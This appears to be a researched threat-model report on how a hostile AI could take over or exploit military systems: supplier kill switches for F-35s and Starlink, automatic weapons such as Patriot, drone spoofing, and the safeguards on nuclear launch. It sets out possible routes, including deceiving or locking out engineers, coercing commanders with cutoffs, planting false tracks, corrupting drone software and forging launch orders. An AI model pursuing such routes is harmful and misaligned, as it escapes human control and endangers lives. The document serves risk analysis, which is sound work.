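The F-35 receives its mission data through a support network called ALIS, which a newer one, ODIN, is gradually replacing. The data describes enemy air defenses, and the aircraft uses it to identify threats and plot the route on which it is hardest to detect. Most foreign buyers rely on facilities in the United States to program and test this data. In 2009, the United States refused Britain's request for its own laboratory to do this work.

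False mission data could be more dangerous than missing data. TWZ has warned that attackers might use ALIS or ODIN to feed bad information to the jets. A pilot who trusted a false picture of enemy radars could fly within range of a missile battery, but would still control the aircraft and the release of its bombs. The deception would work only until pilots stopped trusting the data.

Israel avoided much of this dependence by negotiating the right to operate its F-35s outside the ALIS/ODIN network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defense, Gijs Tuinman, said that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". He gave no details, and nobody has publicly shown that it can be done. Even if it worked, the country would probably lose future upgrades.

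Turkey's experience is better evidence of what a supplier will do. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defense system, and blocked the delivery of jets and parts that Turkey had already paid for. Turkey never received the jets, so the case doesn't show how long an F-35 fleet could keep flying without American support. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at RUSI, thinks many allies have a bigger problem, because they also rely on the United States for targeting, long-range communications and munitions.

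### How users get around a cutoff

Armed forces often find substitutes, although these tend to be worse. Ukraine's midrange drone crews have tried cellular networks, an Israeli satellite service called HiSKY, and relays between drones, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, reprinted from The Wall Street Journal. Cellular signals are easier to jam, HiSKY needs specialists on hand during each mission, and the relays often delay the video. Many drones also have to go back to their manufacturer before they can use a different network. One pilot called this "more work for the same result".

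The speed limit did not affect other Ukrainian drones. Most short-range drones use ordinary radio or fiber-optic cable, and the drones that strike refineries deep inside Russia don't use Starlink. Russian units also fell back on radios, cables and wireless bridges after February's cutoff. *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* (Thubron, 2026) reports that they also advertised for Ukrainian civilians who would register terminals in their own names.

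Substitutes matter less if a cutoff comes at a critical moment. Ukraine eventually retook Beryslav, but a new network would not have helped the troops who were trying to surround the Russians there that day.

### If an AI took over a supplier

An AI that gained control of a supplier's systems could use whatever control the supplier has over equipment in the field. Without entering a military network, it could cut a force's communications or limit where its drones fly. This might be the easier route, because there is better evidence that AI models can break into company networks than into classified ones. But SpaceX and Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, are large defense contractors and probably protect their most important systems much better than the average company does.

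An AI might also get a supplier's staff to act for it. Reuters reported that employees carried out Musk's order for the Kherson shutdown even though it shocked some of them. A convincing forgery of such an order might have had the same effect, at least until someone checked with him. AI companies are suppliers too, and their control over models they have sold to the military was part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

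Political restraint would protect customers less from a hostile AI than from a government, because the AI would have little reason to care about the political and commercial consequences. The United States has good reasons not to ground its allies' F-35s. Doing so would break contracts and drive buyers away, and the United States depends on allied companies, including Britain's BAE Systems, to build its own weapons.

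Confusion over who was responsible for a shutdown could give an AI more time. During the Kherson shutdown, Ukrainian soldiers couldn't tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or something else. In October 2026 an adviser to Ukraine's president told the Associated Press that "we can only guess" who decides on the limits. But SpaceX's engineers should be able to find out what had happened much faster. They restored the network within a few hours in July 2025. An AI would have to deceive those engineers or lock them out to keep control.

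Even then, it could mostly just cut weapons off, which is of limited use to a captor who needs them to work. It could also threaten a cutoff unless commanders obeyed. The United States reportedly made a similar threat in October 2026, saying it would stop sharing intelligence and block arms deliveries unless Ukraine stopped attacking Russian oil refineries. According to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*, Ukraine suspended the attacks for a time under American pressure, but resumed them when Russia kept striking Ukrainian energy facilities.

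## How much of an arsenal can fire without a crew?

Few weapons in service today can fire with nobody involved, although a growing number can fire without a person approving each shot. No public source gives the share of any country's arsenal in either group. The share would depend on whether one counted weapons by number or by cost, because cheap drones outnumber everything else while a few dozen warships cost far more than all the drones together. It would also depend on the definition of "autonomous weapons", and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human help once someone activates it, even if it runs at a headquarters and commands other weapons.

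A captor would care more about what people have to do before a weapon can fire, and before it can fire again, than about how the weapon is labeled.

### From crewed ships to drones that fly alone

Tanks, warships and piloted aircraft need people aboard for nearly everything. The US Navy has more than 70 Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, its most common warship, and each carries roughly 300 people.

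Automatic defenses need people to load them and switch them on, but not necessarily to approve each shot. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Its maker has built roughly 900. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of firing before sailors have to reload it. Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, can launch interceptors automatically at targets that meet criteria the crew has set. Patriot has a similar mode. The US Army has 15 Patriot battalions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). A typical battalion has three to five batteries, according to The War Zone's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, which puts the total between 45 and 75. The only crewed part of a battery's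 firing equipment is the control station, which typically holds three people.

A remotely piloted aircraft still has a crew on the ground. A pilot and a sensor operator control the MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known armed example. Weiss (2026), in *US loses at least 45 reaper drones, 25% of fleet*, reports that the Air Force and Marine Corps had about 185 Reapers before the war with Iran and lost at least 45 during it.

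Loitering munitions are small flying bombs that can circle while an operator looks for a target. Each can be used only once, because it destroys itself in the attack. Public data on how many exist is poor, but the Pentagon's Replicator program bought many of one type, the Switchblade 600, at roughly $100,000 each. Replicator was supposed to deliver thousands of uncrewed systems of all kinds by August 2025 but fell short, according to Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025).

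Some drones need no operator after launch. The simplest fly to coordinates a person entered beforehand and explode there, while more advanced ones pick out a target themselves. No reliable count of either exists. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts adversaries' combined output at millions of uncrewed systems a year, but that figure includes every kind, and most probably still have a human pilot.

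### A destroyer, a Patriot battery, a Reaper and a store of drones

Suppose a captor controlled the software of four weapons and the weapons' owners refused to help any further. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume nobody actively tries to stop the weapon.

| Weapon | Who loads, fuels and arms it | Who approves and launches | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | Dock workers load its missiles, a supply ship refuels it, and its crew runs the engines | The crew, on the captain's authority, though Aegis can fire defensively by itself if the crew has set it to | Probably hours, and about nine days at most |
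| Patriot battery | Five soldiers with a crane reload each launcher, and others keep the generators running | Three people in the control station, under orders from higher headquarters | Until the missiles or the generator fuel run out, perhaps a day |
| MQ-9 Reaper | A ground crew at a forward base | The forward crew handles takeoff, and a distant crew flies the mission and fires | Up to 27 hours if already in the air, or 34 for the extended-range version |
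| Store of one-way attack drones | A small team unpacks, fuels and arms each drone and puts it on a launcher | The same team launches at a target that a commander has approved | One flight of a few hours, or no time at all for a drone still in its crate |

The destroyer's nine days is the time it would take to sail its full range of about 4,400 nautical miles at 20 knots, or 220 hours. It would almost certainly stop sooner, since its engines, generators and cooling systems need constant attention. Its crew would also be standing next to the equipment the captor was trying to use.

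A Patriot battery is more dangerous in the short run. It has up to eight launchers, each holding 4 to 16 interceptors, so a full battery could have 32 to 128 shots ready, and a launcher can fire within nine seconds. A captor might close the airspace over a city for some hours. But reloading one launcher takes up to an hour, according to White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*. Espitia's *Two Patriot crews take top honors in reload competition* reports that the job takes five soldiers, two of whom steady the missile canisters with ropes. Firing even one missile takes the whole battery, including the generator mechanics, according to an account from U.S. Air Forces Central.

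The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* describes how a team near the battlefield launches and lands the aircraft, while a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission over a long-distance link. A captor who seized that link could use any Reapers that were armed and in the air, but the rest of the fleet would stay on the ground until somebody fuelled it. Each Reaper can carry up to eight Hellfire missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*.

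One-way attack drones need the fewest people per weapon and keep well in storage. The American LUCAS, modelled on Iran's Shahed-136, costs between $20,000 and $50,000, according to the Russian site Newsinfo's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*. A thousand would therefore cost $20 million to $50 million, about as much as a single Reaper. A hostile AI could not use drones in a warehouse without people to fuel them, arm them and put them on launchers. Once soldiers have done this for several hundred drones, the AI would need only the launch command and the target list.

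The share of an arsenal that someone could fire through software alone changes from day to day. It is small in peacetime, because most weapons are unloaded, unfuelled or switched off. It rises sharply in a crisis, when crews load everything they can and commanders are most inclined to leave automatic modes on.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Keeping people at the controls does not guarantee that they control the weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crewed American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

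The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its aircrew, so it did not answer the battery's signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the soldiers with a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

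The investigators found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were far too broad, because they covered models from all over the world instead of just the ones Iraq had. They also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the soldiers had waited, but the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system.

In the second case, no one meant to fire. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without shooting. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that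 the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and with no missile there, its interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18.

Only the F-18 shooting was a case of a machine killing by itself, though both shootings are often described that way. Soldiers decided to shoot at the Tornado, based on little more than the computer's output. The Defense Science Board (2005) called Patriot's operating procedures "largely automatic" and poorly suited to the war, in which Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. By the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

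Hawley argues that people are bad at supervising machines that rarely need intervention. They get bored, lose track of the situation and then have seconds to overrule a computer that is usually right. In his experience, developers claimed to have met the requirement for human control even when it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". If he is right, an intruder might not have to defeat the crew, since putting a convincing false track on the screen might get the crew, or the automatic mode, to fire. This deception would give the intruder far less choice of target than real control would. The interference behind the F-18's loss was accidental, but the battery's crew had no way to tell.

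The military regained control of the batteries on its second attempt. Putting the launchers on standby had failed, so the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and they launched nothing more in that war. According to the Congressional Research Service, such incidents led the Army to stop using automatic mode, and a person now makes the final decision. It isn't clear how this fits with Hawley's view that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part directly. The system still has an automatic mode, so an intruder with full control of the computer might be able to turn it on.

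### Attempts on uncrewed aircraft

The public record contains several attempts to interfere with drones, and none in which outsiders are known to have fired an armed one.

Iran's claim to have taken control of the RQ-170 drone it displayed in December 2011 is still the most impressive of its kind. The United States asked for the aircraft back, so there is little doubt that Iran had it. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that his side had cut the drone's communications and fed it false position signals, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its home base. Many specialists doubted this, because the American military encrypts its satellite-navigation signals. Even if the engineer was telling the truth, Iran gave the aircraft a false position but did not take over its crew's controls.

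In October 2011, Wired reported that a virus was recording the keystrokes of Predator and Reaper crews at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The Air Force replied that the program stole login details, had arrived on portable drives, and had infected a support network separate from the one used to fly the aircraft. It called the malware a nuisance and said that pilots had kept control throughout. Nobody outside the Air Force could check this, but no evidence has emerged of a drone malfunctioning as a result. Portable drives were already a known weakness, since USB drives had carried the agent.btz malware into classified networks three years earlier.

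In June 2012, at a demonstration for American officials at White Sands, New Mexico, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys spoofed the satellite navigation of the university's own small helicopter drone from roughly half a mile away. The drone dropped toward the ground until a safety pilot took over. This is the best documented of the three cases, and it involved the easiest target, because the drone relied on unencrypted civilian signals. It shows that an outsider can push such an aircraft off course, but flying it somewhere useful for an hour would be much harder.

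Operators lose the link to a drone far more often than an enemy takes it over, and a Reaper that has lost its link is no use to either side. An official quoted by Weiss said that some of the Reapers lost in the Iran war crashed after their operators lost contact, though he did not say how many or whether Iran was responsible.

### Autonomy against jamming

Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. A pilot wearing a video headset flies each drone, usually over a radio link that Russian forces try to jam. Drone makers have responded with fiber-optic cables and with software that keeps a drone on the target its pilot has chosen, even if the link is jammed in the last few hundred meters.

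Removing the link improves security because an intruder can no longer use it to take over a drone in flight. But the owner can't recall the drone either, so an attacker would turn to the software, map and target description loaded before launch. Corrupting those for a whole production run would be a form of supply-chain attack, and the owner might not notice it until several hundred drones flew the wrong way.

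For now, a captor would also have to deal with the weapons' technical problems. In Pentagon exercises with Replicator systems, software often failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles, according to Newsmax's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. A Pentagon analysis found that many of the systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed satellite navigation and communications, which gives the military a strong reason to make the next ones more independent.

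The US military is also building larger machines that can operate without a crew. In 2021 the Navy launched a missile from a test ship that can sail without a crew. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since built Defiant, a 180-foot ship with no living quarters. Newsinfo reports that the Air Force plans to have at least 500 uncrewed combat aircraft by 2032 and perhaps 1,000 later, though its account of the program contains at least one doubtful date. Two companies are building the airframes and six are writing the software that flies them.

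### Project Agincourt and the proposed command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan to unite the American military's scattered drone efforts under a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that an interim effort, Project Agincourt, will spend a year preparing for the command. Owen West, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead the project.

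The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. The president can create it under existing law, according to the National Law Review, but its commander needs Senate confirmation, and some of the buying powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, calls for a nominee by 7 January 2027 and a first working version of the command by 1 October. Funding is less certain, because a $54 billion request for the group meant to help launch the command depends on a separate budget bill with a difficult path through Congress, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth's Big Project*. The Army wants to field autonomous systems by fiscal 2028, yet it returned its experimental drone battalion to ordinary infantry work,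 according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates LaNeve to Lead Army Amid Autonomous Systems Push*. Officials said that the battalion was always temporary.

The command's effect on the risk of capture depends on whether it only buys drones or also operates them. Mark Cancian, an analyst at CSIS, told Defense One that it would be "a very bad idea" for the command to take over drone operations from all the services. His concern was coordination with other troops, but a headquarters that directed every service's drones would also be a far more valuable target than any single unit. If the command only bought drones, it would affect the risk mainly through the software it chose. If it bought one control program for everything, an intruder would need to learn only one. West and Strasiser seem to want more variety. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous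 Warfare*, they wrote that each theater should "build its own mix".

The Army's goals for fiscal 2028 also include autonomous boats that carry supplies. Machines that do supply work could matter more than another thousand attack drones to a hostile AI trying to keep control of captured forces.

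## What stops an unauthorized nuclear launch?

Launching an American nuclear missile requires more people to cooperate than firing almost any other weapon. They follow a fixed sequence in which they check who gave the order and whether the message is genuine, and no officer can complete it alone. The sequence is very good at stopping a rogue officer but weaker against a false order with the right codes, which a hostile AI would probably want to send.

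### From the president to the missile

Only the president can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. He doesn't need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the system, explains in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that the defense secretary gives advice if asked but, contrary to common belief, does not confirm the order.

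A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase containing the war plans. The president would normally confer with his advisers over a secure link and then choose an option. Staff in the Pentagon's war room, who listen to the conference, ask him to prove his identity with a code from the "biscuit", a card he carries. The check takes a few seconds. An impostor who could imitate his voice perfectly would still need the code.

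The war room then turns his decision into an Emergency Action Message, the encrypted order to the forces. Blair describes it as shorter than a tweet. It specifies the war plan and the time to begin, and includes one code to unlock the weapons and another to show that the order is genuine. The military sends it over several radio and satellite channels at once, so that at least one copy should get through.

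For the land-based Minuteman missiles, the message reaches underground launch control centers, each staffed by two officers and normally responsible for ten missiles. The silos are at least three miles apart, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015). The officers compare the code in the message with sealed codes in their safe. At an older launch center described by the National Park Service, the commander read the codes aloud while the deputy verified and repeated them. If the codes match, the officers take out two launch keys.

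The two officers then must act at the same moment. In the older Minuteman II system, the keys were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. Today's crews turn a key and three switches together, which sends one "launch vote" to the missile. A launch takes votes from two separate crews, an Air Force officer explains to Wiese in *The myth of the big red button*, so at least four officers in two places must take part.

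Blair estimates that a Minuteman crew needs little more than a minute to carry out a launch order, and that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cites his point that nobody can reverse the order afterward. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, could try to send a termination message, but he thinks it would almost certainly arrive too late. With most weapons, defenders who discover a false order can still cut links or switch to manual control, but they would have to discover a false order to launch these missiles before the crews turned their keys.

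### What a matching code proves

The president's card and the crews' sealed codes authenticate different steps of a launch order. The president uses the card to prove his identity to the war room, but he does not hold the codes that the crews check. According to Blair, only the war room and alternate command centers, such as Strategic Command's, hold those. When the codes match, the crews assume that the order came from the president, but a match shows only that it came from someone with access to the codes.

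An intruder who obtained the codes and could send a properly formatted message would therefore not need the president. There is no public evidence that anyone has come close. Wiese reports that the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes and that the agency protects them with its most up-to-date encryption. Maintenance teams change the missiles' own codes by hand every year. One squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming has to visit 5 launch centers and 50 silos and can manage only about 10 changes a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance*. A single silo at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota can take up to 20 hours, according to the magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*. The process is slow, but it means that a stolen code expires and that nobody can reset the missiles over a network.

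The protection weakens once a nuclear war has started. If the president approves a strike along with backup plans, the military may already have the unlock codes for selected further strikes. According to an article in War on the Rocks, those strikes would need no new authentication by the president, because later orders are assumed to follow his guidance.

Blair favors adding people near the top of the chain of command. Under one proposal he discusses, the defense secretary would confirm that an order to use nuclear weapons first really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. He thinks this would help against intruders who generate false presidential commands. It probably would if the secretary reached the president by a separate route, because a forger would then have to compromise both routes. These checks would also take time, so the proposal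 covers only first use, not retaliation against missiles already in flight.

### The two-person rule

The two-person rule requires two authorized people to carry out any critical step together. In 1958 Fred Iklé, then a researcher at RAND, led a study of how an accident or a disturbed individual might set off a nuclear weapon. It recommended requiring more than one person for critical steps, putting coded locks on weapons and screening the people who handled them. Within a few years American forces were adopting versions of all three measures.

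Suppose, for illustration, that each officer would wrongly go along with a launch 1 percent of the time. If a launch requires two officers and they decide independently, both would wrongly go along with it once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01). Requiring a second crew of two, who also decide independently, reduces this to once in 100 million.

But all four officers receive the same message and check it in the same way. If a forgery that fools one of them always fools the others, the chance goes back up to 1 percent, however many officers take part. If it fools the second officer only half the times that it fools the first, the chance of fooling both is 0.5 percent, 50 times higher than for two independent officers. A forgery with valid codes would succeed far more than 1 percent of the time, because crews train to obey such an order and most presumably would.

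The two-person rule guards against a rogue person much better than against a false order that looks valid. An AI that could send a valid message wouldn't need to persuade anyone. The rule is strongest against an AI that tries to talk officers into a launch, because the AI would have to persuade four people in two underground capsules, and they would still lack the unlock codes.

### Permissive action links

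A permissive action link (PAL) is a device in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the correct code. It protects against people who have the weapon but not the authority to use it, such as thieves, allied soldiers or an American unit acting alone.

Permissive action links (PALs) began with worries about allies. In 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases in Europe found American nuclear weapons mounted on allied aircraft, some guarded by a single American sentry. President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons in NATO in June 1962. The Federation of American Scientists connects their wider use with the Cuban missile crisis that October, when some of Kennedy's advisers felt they were losing control of the nuclear forces. Its 2026 paper on modernizing nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) adds that PALs were meant to slow the process to give people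 a last chance to intervene.

A coded lock prevents unauthorized launches only if its code is secret. Blair claimed that until 1977 the Air Force kept the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles set to all zeros, because it worried more about failing to launch in a war than about an unauthorized launch. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but if Blair was right, then for years the locks would have stopped almost no one who worked with the missiles.

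PALs also don't help much against the kind of forged order that worries Blair. The genuine message includes the unlock code, so someone who could produce the whole message would have the code too.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

The Pentagon screens the people who work with nuclear weapons under its Personnel Reliability Program, which grew out of screening schemes of the early 1960s. Supervisors and medical staff watch for drug use, heavy drinking, mental illness, money trouble and other signs that someone may be unreliable. Wiese notes that the program is meant to remove people who might refuse a real launch order as well as people who might launch without one.

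In 1977, the program disqualified about 5,000 of its nearly 119,000 people, or roughly 4 percent, according to Pentagon figures. Drug abuse was among the most common reasons, and few of those disqualified were likely planning to misuse a weapon. The figure shows that supervisors acted on what they found, but also that thousands of people had already been working with nuclear weapons before the Pentagon came to consider them unreliable. The number of people in the program fell sharply after the Cold War, so the 1977 total is a poor guide to how many are disqualified today.

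Screening officers for individual faults does not protect against forged orders. A sincere, sober and well-trained officer would pass the screening and still carry out a forged order if its codes matched those in the safe.

### Bombers and submarines

In peacetime, American bombers carry no nuclear weapons. Ground crews would first have to take the weapons out of guarded storage and load them. Blair estimates that even bombers on full alert would need about eight hours to fly from their American bases to near the borders of their targets, and commanders could recall them on the way. A captor who sent them a false order would have to maintain the deception all that time, while hundreds of people had a chance to notice it.

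A submarine could fire its missiles about 15 minutes after the president's order. It has no neighboring launch center to act as a check, so the safeguards depend on several officers in the same crew. For most of the Cold War, American submarine crews had everything they needed to fire. Since the 1990s, a key the captain needs has been locked in a safe on board, and the combination comes with the launch order.

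Blair adds that if an order arrived without any earlier rise in alert, submarines would surface to confirm it. In a 2017 New York Times article, he attributed this to a weakness the Pentagon found in the mid-1990s, which could have let outside hackers take control of a Navy radio transmitter in Maine used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. He wrote that the Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not accept an unexpected order without verifying it through a second source. Blair based this account on interviews with military officials, and there seems to be no public document to confirm it.

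The Federation of American Scientists says submarines do not surface to receive orders, because surfacing would reveal their position. Both accounts could be right, since a submarine could receive an order underwater and surface only to question it. If Blair is right about the second source, submarines have a protection that the missile crews' two-person rule does not provide, because a forger would have to deceive the crew twice by different routes. In a crisis, though, crews would already be on higher alert, so an order would be less likely to seem unexpected.

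### Three failures

The safeguards have failed several times, though in none of the best-known cases did anyone try to launch a weapon.

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base mounted six cruise missiles on a B-52 bomber without realizing that the missiles carried nuclear warheads. The aircraft flew to Louisiana the next day, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed that the warheads were missing from storage. Several groups should have checked the missiles along the way. Five independent checks that each missed such a mistake 10 percent of the time would all miss it only once in 100,000 times. But each group seems to have relied on the one before it, so the extra checks added little. A thief would still have had to get past the warheads' permissive action links (PALs), but the first safeguard, knowing where the weapons were, had failed.

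The second failure, at F.E. Warren on 23 October 2010, involved equipment. Launch crews lost contact with 50 of the United States' 450 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force blamed a circuit card that had come loose in an underground computer, and said that an aircraft could still have launched the missiles. Blair wrote in his New York Times article that the crews could not have told whether someone else was trying to launch them. He added that a later investigation found that hackers might have been able to shut down missile guidance systems through internet connections at the silos. That weakness would have let an intruder disable missiles for the days or weeks that repairs took, but not fire them.

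In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that a drug investigation had uncovered cheating at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where launch officers had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests. At one point 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers were suspended. Many of them could probably have passed honestly, but they felt they needed perfect scores to be promoted. The Air Force said the cheating had not put the missiles at risk, because crews also had to prove their skills in simulators.

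The test cheating at Malmstrom is a problem for the two-person rule, which assumes that one officer will challenge the other. When nearly half of a base's crews are suspected of the same misconduct, the officers are not independent of one another. Sharing test answers is very different from joining an illegal launch, but officers who cover for each other over small things may also be slower to question an odd message.

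### Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan

Britain relies much more on its crews. All its nuclear weapons are on submarines, and the missiles have no PALs, so a crew could physically fire them without a code from shore. Officers on board authenticate the prime minister's order. Each new prime minister also writes "letters of last resort", which tell the submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The Federation of American Scientists found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. A hacker ashore could not seize a British missile by stealing an unlock code, because none exists, but a crew that accepted a false order could fire the missile.

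In Russia, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase linked to the command system. Published accounts disagree on whether the president could order a launch without the other two. The General Staff sends the unlock codes, and by some accounts it can also fire land-based missiles remotely, without the local crews. If so, an attacker who controlled the General Staff's command post would have to get past fewer people than in the United States. Russia also has Perimeter, a system designed to pass on a retaliatory order if the leadership is dead.

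China and Pakistan have long relied on keeping warheads physically separate from the missiles that would carry them. China's Central Military Commission controls its nuclear weapons, and for decades China stored most of its warheads away from the missiles. Recent Pentagon reports describe a move toward launch on warning, which means launching on evidence of an incoming attack before it lands and requires some missiles to have their warheads attached. Pakistan is also thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft. Its officials say they use coded locks, a rule requiring two or three people to act together, and a reliability program modeled on the American one, but outsiders can't check those claims.

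Warheads stored apart from their missiles are very hard for software to capture, because people have to drive them to the missiles and attach them. That protection disappears when a state disperses its weapons in a crisis. Johnson and Krabill found that Chinese analysts tend to see their country's nuclear command system as vulnerable to cyber intrusion, while Russian analysts tend to think theirs is more isolated. In 2013 a senator asked General Robert Kehler, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, whether Russia and China could stop a cyberattack from launching one of their missiles, and he said he didn't know.

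### What the cyber studies conclude

In most published work on hacking nuclear weapons, disruption and deception are greater concerns than an outsider firing a missile. When the Defense Science Board called in 2013 for the Pentagon to protect its nuclear forces first, its main concern was whether they would still work. It wanted Strategic Command to ensure that nuclear communications and delivery systems would survive a cyberattack by the most capable states. At that point nobody had tested the whole system against such an attack.

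In *Hacking the Bomb* (2018), the British political scientist Andrew Futter distinguishes attacks meant to enable a launch, directly or by deceiving the people in charge, from attacks meant to disable weapons or communications. He thinks states have more reason to disable an enemy's weapons, while terrorists might prefer to cause a launch. A hostile AI might want an enemy's missiles disabled, as a state would, or it might want a war that most states would try to avoid. Futter also argues that more complex systems contain more mistakes for attackers to find, and he recommends keeping nuclear systems simple and separate from other networks.

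Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis reached a similar conclusion in a 2018 study for Chatham House, a British research institute. They judged that attempts to attack nuclear weapons systems were fairly likely and becoming more so, and they pointed to weaknesses in supply chains and communications. They also warned that leaders who suspect an intruder in their systems may doubt both the warnings they receive and their own ability to retaliate, even if the intruder has done nothing.

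These studies rely on public information, so they can describe general weaknesses but can't show that anyone could get through a particular set of safeguards. Officials who know the details have reasons to sound confident, and Congress has not relied on their assurances alone. Federal law requires the Pentagon to assess NC3's resilience to cyberattack every year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Congress also ordered an independent review of risks, including cyber risks, that could lead to unauthorized or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons.

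### Old equipment and its digital replacements

By some estimates, American NC3 consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on running and modernizing them from 2025 through 2034. The work includes new warning and communications satellites, a replacement for the airborne command post that would carry the president in a nuclear war, and new aircraft to relay orders to submarines.

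Much of the old equipment is hard to hack because it is isolated and unfamiliar. Until 2019 a system that sent messages to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks. In Wiese's article, one officer describes the missile fields as "off the grid" in most situations, and another calls the age of the equipment "protection through antiquity". If Blair was right about the internet connections that investigators found at the silos, the missile fields were not always isolated. The age of the equipment is becoming less reassuring, given how the GPT-6 Astra models coped with unfamiliar systems in AISI's tests, but the lack of a connection is still a real barrier.

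Old systems also become harder to maintain as parts and experts grow scarce. A system from the 1970s may have no good way to detect an intruder or show why it failed. At Warren in 2010, the crews could see only that 50 missiles had dropped off their screens, not why.

Digital replacements can encrypt messages better and monitor themselves, but the Federation of American Scientists sees a particular risk where they connect to old equipment. It is also concerned about certification, the formal process for proving that a nuclear system does exactly what it should. Certification suits a closed system with clear boundaries, but the newer design spreads the work across many satellites, some of them commercial. The Pentagon is also deploying networks that may contribute to NC3 without having been certified for it. The current nuclear communications satellites were certified, but they mostly carry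 ordinary military traffic, so many more users can connect to them.

Modernization will probably help intruders block or falsify information more than it helps them fire a missile. Sensors and communications are getting most of the new connections, while a launch still depends on secret codes and on people turning keys. This judgment would change if software replaced those physical steps. The Air Force plans to rebuild the launch centers for Sentinel, the missile that will succeed Minuteman, but it has published little about how crews will launch it. In a 2024 law, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision, but this statement of policy does not specify what the actions must be.

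### Why blocking a launch may be easier than causing one

Stronger negative control can weaken positive control, because any check that can stop a false order can also stop a real one. If each of two officers wrongly refuses 1 percent of valid orders, a crew that needs both to act will fail to carry out about 2 percent of them. Requiring a code from outside keeps a submarine's crew from firing on its own, but the submarine could be unable to retaliate if an attack killed everyone who knew the code. Britain accepts less negative control partly to avoid that problem. If Blair's story about the zeros is true, the US Air Force once made the same choice without telling its civilian superiors.

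The checks also make it easier for an intruder to prevent a launch. Suppose an order has to pass five steps, and the intruder has an even chance of defeating each one. The intruder then has about a 3 percent chance of defeating all five, which is necessary to cause a launch, but about a 97 percent chance of defeating at least one, which is enough to block it.

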